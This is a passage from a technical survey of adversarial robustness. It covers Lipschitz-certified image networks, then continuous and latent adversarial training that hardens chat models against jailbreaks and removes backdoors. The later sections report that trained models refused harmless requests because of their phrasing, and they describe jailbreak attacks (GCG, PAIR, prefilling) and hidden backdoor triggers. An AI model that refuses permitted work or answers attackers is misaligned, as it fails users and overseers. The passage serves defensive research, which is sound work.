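A large gap does not show that a network is robust unless the constant is also known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the gap of an ordinary ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 image. The gap was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image. A model also cannot enlarge its certified radius by becoming more confident, the way the logistic model shrank its loss gradient. Multiplying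 every score by ten multiplies both M and L by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged.

The certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

Other kinds of certificate take more computation at test time. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so its running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) note in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that smoothing can need 100,000 evaluations for one input. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one, but the developer has to control the constant throughout training.

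### The product of layer norms

Developers usually bound a deep network's constant one layer at a time. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. Since the layers act one after another, their constants multiply:

Lip(F) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂

This bound can be very loose. For example, suppose a network's first layer is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and its second layer is diag(0.5, 2), which does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound is 4, and any certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 and the bound is over a million.

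Johnson and Rim (2026) explain in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that the bound for a product of matrices is exact only when the direction that one layer stretches most lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. These directions generally do not line up. Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve the length of every vector. Any product of them is also orthogonal, so both the bound and the true norm are 1. This is why most certified networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers.

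Local bounds can also reduce the looseness. On a small digit-recognition network, the method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gave certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product bound. However, each input needs its own local bound, which is valid only inside the region it was computed for.

Standard attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows. The Swin Transformer from the earlier sections would therefore need a different attention mechanism to get a certificate based on a global constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

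### Penalties on the layers

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalised large spectral norms to improve accuracy on new data. Weight decay shrinks a matrix in every direction, while this penalty acts only on the direction that the matrix stretches most. The usual way to find that direction is the power method, which stores a vector u for each layer and repeats three steps:

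1. Multiply u by Wᵀ and scale the result to length one, giving v.
2. Multiply v by W and scale the result to length one, giving a new u.
3. Estimate the norm as uᵀWv.

The weights change so little between updates that one round per update is enough. A round takes about as much arithmetic as passing one more image forward and backward through the layer, which is well under 1% of an update with a batch of 256. The method also stores one extra vector per layer. The penalty lowers the norms without fixing them at a particular value, so after training the developer still has to compute a reliable bound before issuing certificates.

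Parseval networks keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, start from a bound on the cross-entropy loss under attack. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the average worst-case loss exceeds the average clean loss by at most √2·L·ε. To keep L small, they penalise

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. They leave this term out of the training loss and instead take one gradient step on it after every ordinary update:

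W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The step changes each singular value s, the factor by which the matrix stretches one of its principal directions, to (1 + β)s − βs³. A value of 1 does not change. With β = 0.5, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.688 after one step, 0.869 after two and 0.975 after three. Cisse and colleagues stop after one step because repeating it until the matrix is orthogonal would take too long. The step needs two matrix multiplications per layer and temporary memory for the results, but no further pass through the network. For very wide fully connected layers, they suggest updating only a random subset of the rows.

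Parseval networks matched the clean accuracy of ordinary networks and were more robust to attack. Adding adversarial examples to their training made them even more robust. But these tests predate AutoAttack. The networks' weight matrices are also only approximately orthogonal, which does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Layers with a constant of at most 1

Other methods build the limit into the layer. The optimiser adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into a layer whose constant is at most 1 whatever their values. Training evaluates the formula in every forward pass and differentiates through it in every backward pass. Three examples show how different the formulas can be:

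- Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale a free matrix P. They divide column i by the square root of the sum of the absolute entries in row i of PᵀP. For diag(2, 0.5), this divides the columns by 2 and 0.5 and gives the identity.
- Cayley layers start from a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and compute (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. For convolutions they do this in the frequency domain, with a separate matrix inversion for each frequency.
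- Convex potential layers (CPL) compute x − (2/‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b). They apply two convolutions with the same weights and use the power method to find ‖W‖₂.

The time these formulas add depends on the shape of the layer. Prach and colleagues estimate that an ordinary convolution takes about b·s²·c²·k² multiplications, for a batch of b images of s × s positions with c channels and a k × k kernel. The AOL rescaling takes about c³·k⁴, whatever the batch size. In their medium-sized network, with batches of 256, the rescaling takes 0.2% as many multiplications as the convolution in the first block (64 channels, 32 × 32 positions) and slightly more than the convolution in the fourth (512 channels, 4 × 4 positions).

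Memory can be a bigger problem. For a 3 × 3 convolution on 32 × 32 positions, Cayley's weight computations need about 170 times the memory of the ordinary kernel, because Cayley expands the kernel to the full size of the image.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, enforce the limit through the optimiser. The weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix, so they stay orthogonal. The multiplier is a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute exactly. But large networks are trained in small steps, so a few terms of its series are enough, and each update needs at most five additional matrix multiplications per weight matrix. Once per epoch, a slower calculation removes the accumulated error. The method does not work directly on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions and mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of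 the channels one position sideways, up or down.

### The cost in expressive power and clean accuracy

Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a constant of 1 and leaves every prediction unchanged, so a limit on the global constant does not by itself rule out any decision boundary that a Lipschitz network can produce. Accuracy falls because the scores for different classes must also differ by a useful gap, and because the developer limits each layer separately instead of the whole network.

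In the example above, scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 gives diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). Together they shrink every input to a quarter of its size, and the score gaps shrink with it. Training could replace these two layers with identity matrices, but such a replacement does not always exist.

For instance, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into (x, −x), the last adds the two activations, and both layers have a norm of √2. The product bound is therefore 2, although the absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 gives |x|/2. ReLU is part of the problem because it discards half of the signal. The MaxMin activation keeps all of it by sorting each pair of values. With MaxMin, weights of (1, −1)/√2 in both layers give each layer a norm of 1, and the network computes exactly |x|.

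Brau and colleagues report proofs that both networks with sorting activations and ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Nobody has yet proved this for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

Finding a good network is harder than showing that one exists. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that these networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it. The choice of loss also affects clean accuracy. A common loss subtracts a margin from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy, so that training keeps widening the gap between that score and the others after the prediction is correct. It also divides the scores by a temperature, and raising the temperature improves certified accuracy at larger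 radii but lowers clean accuracy.

Johnson and Rim penalise the whole network's response along directions calculated from its weights and active units, instead of limiting each layer separately. On handwritten digits, this took about as long as 2.8 PGD steps and matched the robustness of PGD-3 training against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2% of the input's ℓ2 norm. Unlike the per-layer limits, the penalty does not provide a certificate of robustness.

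### Seven kinds of layer compared

Published results for these layers are hard to compare because the networks differ in size and training time. Prach and colleagues gave seven methods the same architecture, loss and optimiser, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each, and trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Because they fixed the training time instead of the number of epochs, networks with slower layers made fewer passes through the data.

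The table shows their medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The epoch counts, which measure speed, come from the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024).

| Layer | Main added work in training | Epochs in 2 hours | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | A second convolution | 522 | 76.6% | 65.1% |
| AOL | Rescaling the weights | 367 | 73.4% | 61.0% |
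| SLL | A second convolution and rescaling | 353 | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| SOC | Five convolutions instead of one | 201 | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| BCOP | Repeated orthogonalisation | 94 | 74.0% | 60.5% |
| Cayley | Matrix inversions by frequency | 70 | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| LOT | Repeated matrix products by frequency | 11 | 72.0% | 58.7% |

CPL was slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the training overhead of orthogonal layers as limited, but in this comparison the overhead depended heavily on the layer. CPL completed 47 times as many epochs as LOT, and the largest version of LOT did not fit into 80 GB of memory. Yet the small LOT network reached 64.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and LOT had the best result on Tiny-ImageNet, at 21.9%.

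Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall and SOC where computation is plentiful. At test time, AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions because the developer can compute their weights once and store them, while CPL still needs two convolutions and SOC needs up to 12. The layers that add a correction to their input (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the rest. Medium-sized networks usually beat large ones, which completed too few epochs in 24 hours.

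### The best certified results of 2025 and 2026

Results have improved greatly since that comparison, mostly through larger networks and more training data. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network that builds its orthogonal layers from reflections. A diffusion model generated the synthetic images listed in the table.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
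|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Synthetic images added 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 108/255, far more than switching to LipNeXt did. Without synthetic images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt lowered certified accuracy at that radius, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. So Lipschitz-constrained networks can also overfit when they are large relative to the dataset.

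Exact orthogonality seems to matter less than one might expect. A network trained with synthetic images and a penalty on its Lipschitz bound reached 78.1% at 36/255, almost the same as BRONet.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255. That certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than the 40.7% BRONet reached with 86 million parameters and synthetic images. Hu and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points because they compare LipNeXt with BRONet without synthetic images. The gain is larger at a budget of 1, where LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an older, much smaller network.

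LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. An epoch took 17.8 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt uses only operations that remain stable in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BRONet's frequency-domain convolutions need higher precision.

### Certified and measured accuracy

*LiST* (2026) states how the two kinds of figure relate for the same model and budget:

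certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy measured under attack

The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, so its true robust accuracy at that radius lies between the two. The other 15.8% are classified correctly but not certified, and may or may not have adversarial examples. An attack could lower the upper limit by finding adversarial examples for some of these images, and a tighter Lipschitz bound could raise the lower limit by certifying others.

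Robust accuracies under different threat models are much harder to compare. Brau and colleagues cite 74% as the best measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from adversarial training on 300 million generated images. LipNeXt's 81.7% does not show that certified training has overtaken adversarial training, because it applies to much smaller perturbations. Its ℓ2 budget of 36/255 is enough to change 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one level each. A full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, the usual budget for adversarial training on this dataset, changes every value by eight levels and has an ℓ2 norm about 12 times as large.

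The difference is even greater on ImageNet. The adversarially trained Swin Transformer had 56.12% measured accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm 43 times as large as 36/255. The two budgets also differ in shape, since an ℓ2 attacker may change a single pixel value by all 36 levels, while the ℓ∞ budget limits each change to 4. Certified networks are therefore provably robust to very small perturbations, and adversarially trained networks resist much larger ones well, but without proof.

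The proof also depends on how the software computes the spectral norm. The power method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and inflates the certified radius. Underestimating the norm by 3% in each of 20 layers would overstate every radius by 84%. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too small instead of too large.

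Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Prach and colleagues left one published method out of their comparison because its code did not produce layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A simple test revealed the error, because the spread of a batch of activations increased from one layer to the next, which cannot happen when the layers have a constant of 1.

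## Regularising language models against adversarial inputs

The penalties described so far assume that an input can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but text cannot. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. The loss therefore has no derivative with respect to a token, so FGSM cannot be applied to tokens directly.

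Text also has no natural limit on the size of a perturbation. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, instead require that the altered text keep its meaning. Within that constraint, an attacker can swap characters, replace words or rewrite whole sentences. In one experiment they cite, look-alike characters cut a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Detectors hardened against one kind of edit often fail against the others.

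Attackers of chat models have even more freedom, because they can add or rewrite as much text as they like. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request its developer trained it to refuse.

The usual workaround is to perturb the vectors inside the model. The first layer replaces each token with a vector called an embedding, and later layers use the embeddings to compute further vectors, called hidden activations. The loss has gradients with respect to both, so PGD works on them much as it does on images. But someone who can only type cannot produce most of the perturbed vectors. For example, two token embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other are 1.41 apart, while perturbations in training are typically limited to about 0.05. Robustness to such small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to different text, so researchers have to test whether it carries over.

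### Smoothness penalties for fine-tuning

The first methods of this kind for large pretrained models were meant to improve accuracy on new text. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models used mainly for classifying text, by minimising

L(θ) + λ · R(θ) + μ · D(θ, θ_old)

Here R is the average over the training texts of

max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of [ KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)) + KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) ]

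and x stands for the embeddings of a text. R is a regulariser much like the TRADES penalty, with the divergence taken in both directions. The maximisation inside it is an attack, which SMART approximates with one gradient step from a slightly noisy starting point. D is a second regulariser. It compares the model's predictions with those of a running average of its earlier weights, and so discourages sudden changes during fine-tuning. Counted as before, an update takes about 7 passes instead of 2.

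On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6%. Without the penalty R, accuracy reached only 84.8%. On RTE, a similar task with 2,500 training examples, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and removing either penalty lowered it by at most 0.4 points.

The evidence on robustness comes from ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI from 51.9% to 56.9%. But nobody wrote new questions to fool the SMART model, so the result is better evidence of generalisation to hard questions than of resistance to attack.

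*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training on the embeddings, with no added penalty. The backward pass in each PGD step can also give the gradient for the weights. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over all K steps and then makes one update, which takes 2K passes, compared with 2(K + 1) for PGD-K. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8.

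These gains were surprising because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. However, Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not address security, and SMART's perturbations changed each embedding entry by at most 0.00001, so both methods are better understood as ways to reduce overfitting than as defences against attacks.

### Training chat models against embedding attacks

Adversarial training on actual text is extremely slow. For example, R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. At each of five search steps, it tries 512 candidate strings and keeps the best.

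Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the request. Their first method, CAT, minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The attack chooses δ to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. The first two terms then train the model to refuse despite δ. The third is a regulariser that preserves ordinary behaviour. Without it, a model could satisfy the first two by refusing everything. CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful request. The second term can fall without limit as the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero. In early experiments it dominated training until models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues stop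 rewarding the model once the harmful answer is unlikely enough.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples. It minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = log [ p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x) ] − log [ p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | x) ]

and p₀ is the original model's probability, computed without the attack. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. Training then aims to make the ratio of refusal to harmful answer, under attack, e² or about 7.4 times what it was in the original model. Overshooting costs as much as falling short, which limits how far the model drifts.

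Lowering β raises the target, which weakens the pull towards the original model. Xhonneux and colleagues reduced β from 0.5 to nearly zero on Gemma, a small model from Google. Jailbreaks became harder to find, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from about 38% to 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

CAPO needs adversarial perturbations during training to make a model robust. Training with the CAPO loss but without perturbations lowered the success rate of text-search attacks by only 2.5 points for Gemma and raised it by 2.5 points for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

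### Training time compared with searched prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes to find one adversarial prompt, while ten gradient steps need 20. Over a full training run, R2D2 takes 165.6 million passes, about 300 times as many as CAPO (553,000) and about 700 times as many as CAT (234,000). These figures count each example separately, not each batch.

Some of the saving comes from shorter training, because R2D2 processed about ten times as many examples as CAT. The difference per example is closer to 70-fold. Xhonneux and colleagues also started with models that could already hold a conversation and trained small add-on matrices in them, while R2D2 started with a base model and had to train it to chat as well. Even so, one R2D2 update took 1,567.8 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 3.2 seconds for CAT. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so its updates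 took about 120 times as long per example.

Using a single attack step would save still more computation, cutting CAPO's passes by three quarters. On Gemma, it reduced the success of text-search attacks by 62.5 points, more than ten steps did, but with somewhat larger losses on general benchmarks. The model showed no sign of the collapse that single-step training can cause in image models, but this was one test on a small model with only one kind of attack.

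### Attack success and needless refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model on 40 harmful requests. In the table, GCG is the kind of token search that R2D2 trains against, and PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that each model answered when they were written in the same commanding style as the harmful ones.

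| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |

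Robustness to embedding perturbations clearly carries over to token searches, but less reliably to rewritten requests. PAIR was as successful against Phi-3-mini after CAT as before, and nearly as successful against Mistral. R2D2 also blocked the attack used in its training but remained open to PAIR. (The paper's text gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% instead of 60%.) With only 40 requests, even an observed success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

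Standard benchmarks such as MMLU can easily miss these refusals because they often leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation. R2D2 scored a respectable 61.7% on MMLU. In conversation, it refused to tell a story when ordered to but complied when asked politely. It also complied with some harmful requests that were phrased politely. It had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing as well as their content.

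CAT does not fully solve this problem. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to the models in conversation format, R2D2 refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, although their scores on the harmless requests were far apart. CAT also lowered Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of answers in conversation out of 10, from 7.28 to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's 5.74.

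It is still unclear why training on small changes to embeddings protects against attacks that use completely different text. Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under token searches had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value implies that only four models were compared. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a proof for a much simpler case, linear transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. Its upper bound on the error under suffix attacks falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. The bound is also small when the singular values of the embedding matrix are neither too large nor too small, which suggests adding a penalty on them. The paper also reports that ER-CAT, a variant of CAT, gives a better balance between robustness and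 usefulness in real language models.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. Let f be the layers up to a chosen point and g the layers after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

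Latent adversarial training uses the robust objective of Mądry and colleagues but perturbs the hidden activations f(x) instead of the input x. It includes an attack but adds no regulariser. Nobody expects real attackers to edit hidden activations, but developers hope that failures are easier to trigger there than through the input, because no one has to find the text that causes them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) attributes this to the more abstract features in deeper layers, which may let a perturbation activate a failure for which the training data has no example.

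Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. As in CAT, the attack searches for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, and training then favours a refusal over that answer. Unlike CAT, it perturbs four layers spread through the network, each within its own budget.

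To preserve ordinary behaviour, they either mixed in ordinary conversations or penalised the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on harmless prompts. The penalty generally worked better. Unlike the TRADES penalty, it compares two models on the same input.

One test combined embedding and latent attacks on Llama-3-8B, an open chat model from Meta. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

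| Training | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training, no attack | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with both attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

Adding the attacks to refusal training reduced jailbreaks well below the level that refusal training achieved alone, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and required nine times as many passes. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The Llama-3 results don't include a model trained with embedding attacks alone, so we can't tell from them how much attacking the deeper layers contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also manually found some requests that got past the training because they were phrased as innocent questions.

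On Llama-2, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes. The reduction in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold, probably because a GPU can evaluate many of R2D2's candidate strings at once.

### Backdoors that the training data did not show

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. Backdoors are hard to remove with ordinary adversarial training because the developer does not know the trigger, and the training sometimes makes them stronger.

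Casper and colleagues implanted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B, each triggered by a keyword that made the model output a nonsense string. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples without any triggers, using random perturbations, embedding attacks or untargeted latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks did with one dataset but worse with the other, even though the backdoors were the same. Some settings of all three methods strengthened the backdoors.

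In an image classifier, latent adversarial training (LAT) was much better than training against pixel attacks at removing backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only slightly better when the trigger was a natural feature of the photograph. Training against perturbed hidden activations can therefore remove failures that nobody specified in advance, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Targeted LAT, which uses more information, had more consistent results. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had hidden a trigger for harmful answers. Their basic experiment did not use the triggers, but it aimed the attack at harmful text in general. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one of the five models, the score with the trigger present was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 with LAT. Without the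 trigger, the two trained versions scored 4.13 and 3.92 respectively. LAT scored higher than preference training on triggered prompts for all five models, though for one it raised the score only to about zero, compared with 3.95 without the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five keyword backdoors in small models, and they knew roughly what each backdoor did. These tests are too narrow to support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training. LAT also weakens a backdoor without identifying its trigger, so the developer needs other evidence to know that the backdoor existed or is gone.

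Experiments on unlearning suggest that some unwanted abilities survive the training. Researchers trained a model to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT), then retrained it up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

### Adaptive attacks and the evaluations of 2026

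In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the method to the model or its defence. Xhonneux and colleagues tried one from 2024 that succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini but on none against the CAT and CAPO versions or against Zephyr with CAT. However, they ran it with its published commands rather than redesigning it to target their own training. A favourable result against existing attacks can mislead, as it did with MART, the image defence that led under PGD but fell behind under AutoAttack.

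They also removed the limit on the embedding perturbations, and the attack then broke every model. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, since the gradients still led to a successful attack. It also means the training gives little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights and can edit the embeddings directly.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) extends CAT and CAPO with a method called WARDEN, which keeps the embedding attack but changes the training loss. WARDEN minimises the worst-case weighted average of the losses on attacked prompts, rather than their plain average. The weights may diverge from equal weights only up to a set limit. The hardest prompts therefore count most, much as MART gives more weight to images that the model gets wrong.

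*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven language models and finds that larger ones are not reliably more robust, and that a defence can work on one model and fail on another. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it, which is not a form of regularisation, cut attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral-7B, attack success was 50% without paraphrasing and 60% with it, according to a provisional scoring method.

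CAT's effectiveness also depends on the model. It protected Zephyr well against PAIR but Mistral only slightly, even though Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. A developer cannot assume that a result from one model will hold for another, even a closely related one.

In the same evaluation, the ranking of models changes with how the researchers judge success. The earlier studies had already found errors in both directions when judging success. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the jailbreaks their automatic grader counted as successful had failed, while Xhonneux and colleagues found harmful answers that their classifier had marked as safe.

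## What a regulariser reveals about a model's weaknesses

Latent adversarial training can weaken a backdoor without giving the developer any idea of what triggered it. Many other regularisers do provide information about a model's weaknesses, in three different senses:

- The penalised quantity measures sensitivity, even in a model trained without the penalty.
- Retraining with a penalty on one feature tests whether a model can do the task without that feature.
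- The input gradients of the retrained model show which parts of an input affect its answer.

None of these is enough to show that a particular feature or direction causes the model's errors.

### Gradient norms of published models

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient in six published ImageNet models, using 10,000 images. They also attacked each image with PGD-10 and averaged the norm separately for images where the attack failed and images where it succeeded. The AutoAttack column shows robust accuracy at 4/255.

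| Model | Training | AutoAttack | Mean norm | PGD-10 failed | PGD-10 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.00% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 34.96% | 56.82 | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0.00% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.16% | 37.42 | 10.96 | 75.90 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 0.00% | 2,408 | 285.9 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 59.56% | 33.73 | 7.08 | 75.64 |

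The gradient norm separates ordinary models from robust ones. For Swin-B, it is 104 times larger after ordinary training than after adversarial training. It also ranks the three robust models correctly by robustness. Within every model, the norm is smaller on images where the attack failed.

The comparison within models is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages are only consistent if the last column includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. For the robust Swin-B, these make up 57% of that group. The loss gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), and p − y is large when the model is wrong, so these images would tend to have large gradients even if the model's scores were no steeper for them. A better test would use only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. The small value of 0.030 for the ordinary ResNet-50 comes from about 25 images, and AutoAttack fooled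 the model on all of them.

The gradient norm is also less useful for comparing models that are already robust. On clean images, the gradient-penalised Swin-B had the same average gradient norm as the PGD-3 model, even though the PGD-3 model was more robust. Their curvature on these images was also similar, with an average Hessian norm of 0.79 for the penalised model and 0.75 for the PGD-3 model, compared with about a million for the ordinary model.

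A measurement over the whole perturbation budget did show a difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the loss at points between two random perturbations with a straight-line estimate. The average squared error was 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ for the penalised model and 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ for the PGD-3 model, though for both models the standard deviation across images was several times the mean. A developer who has trained a model to have small gradients should therefore also measure something other than gradient size, preferably away from the clean images.

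### Locating weak directions

A gradient norm says how sensitive a model is, but not in which directions. The low-rank Householder expansion finds sensitive directions without any derivative with respect to the input. Rim and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and found that adversarial examples for a tsunami-forecasting network lay partly along these directions. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim applied it to image classification and used it to build a training penalty. The expansion starts by rewriting ReLU. For a vector z of inputs to a layer's ReLUs,

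ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|)

where |z| contains the absolute values. Since z and |z| have the same length, a reflection can turn one into the other. Such a reflection has the form I − 2vvᵀ, so

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. For z = (2, −1, −2), v is (0, −1, −2)/√5. Removing the component of z along v leaves (2, 0, 0), which is what ReLU gives.

With every ReLU rewritten this way, a network of L layers becomes a product of matrices, apart from the biases. Multiplying it out gives one term without any v, which is the network with its ReLUs removed, and many terms with at least one v. Together, the terms with a v respond to the input along at most L − 1 directions:

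ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ … W_ℓᵀ (ReLU(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ)

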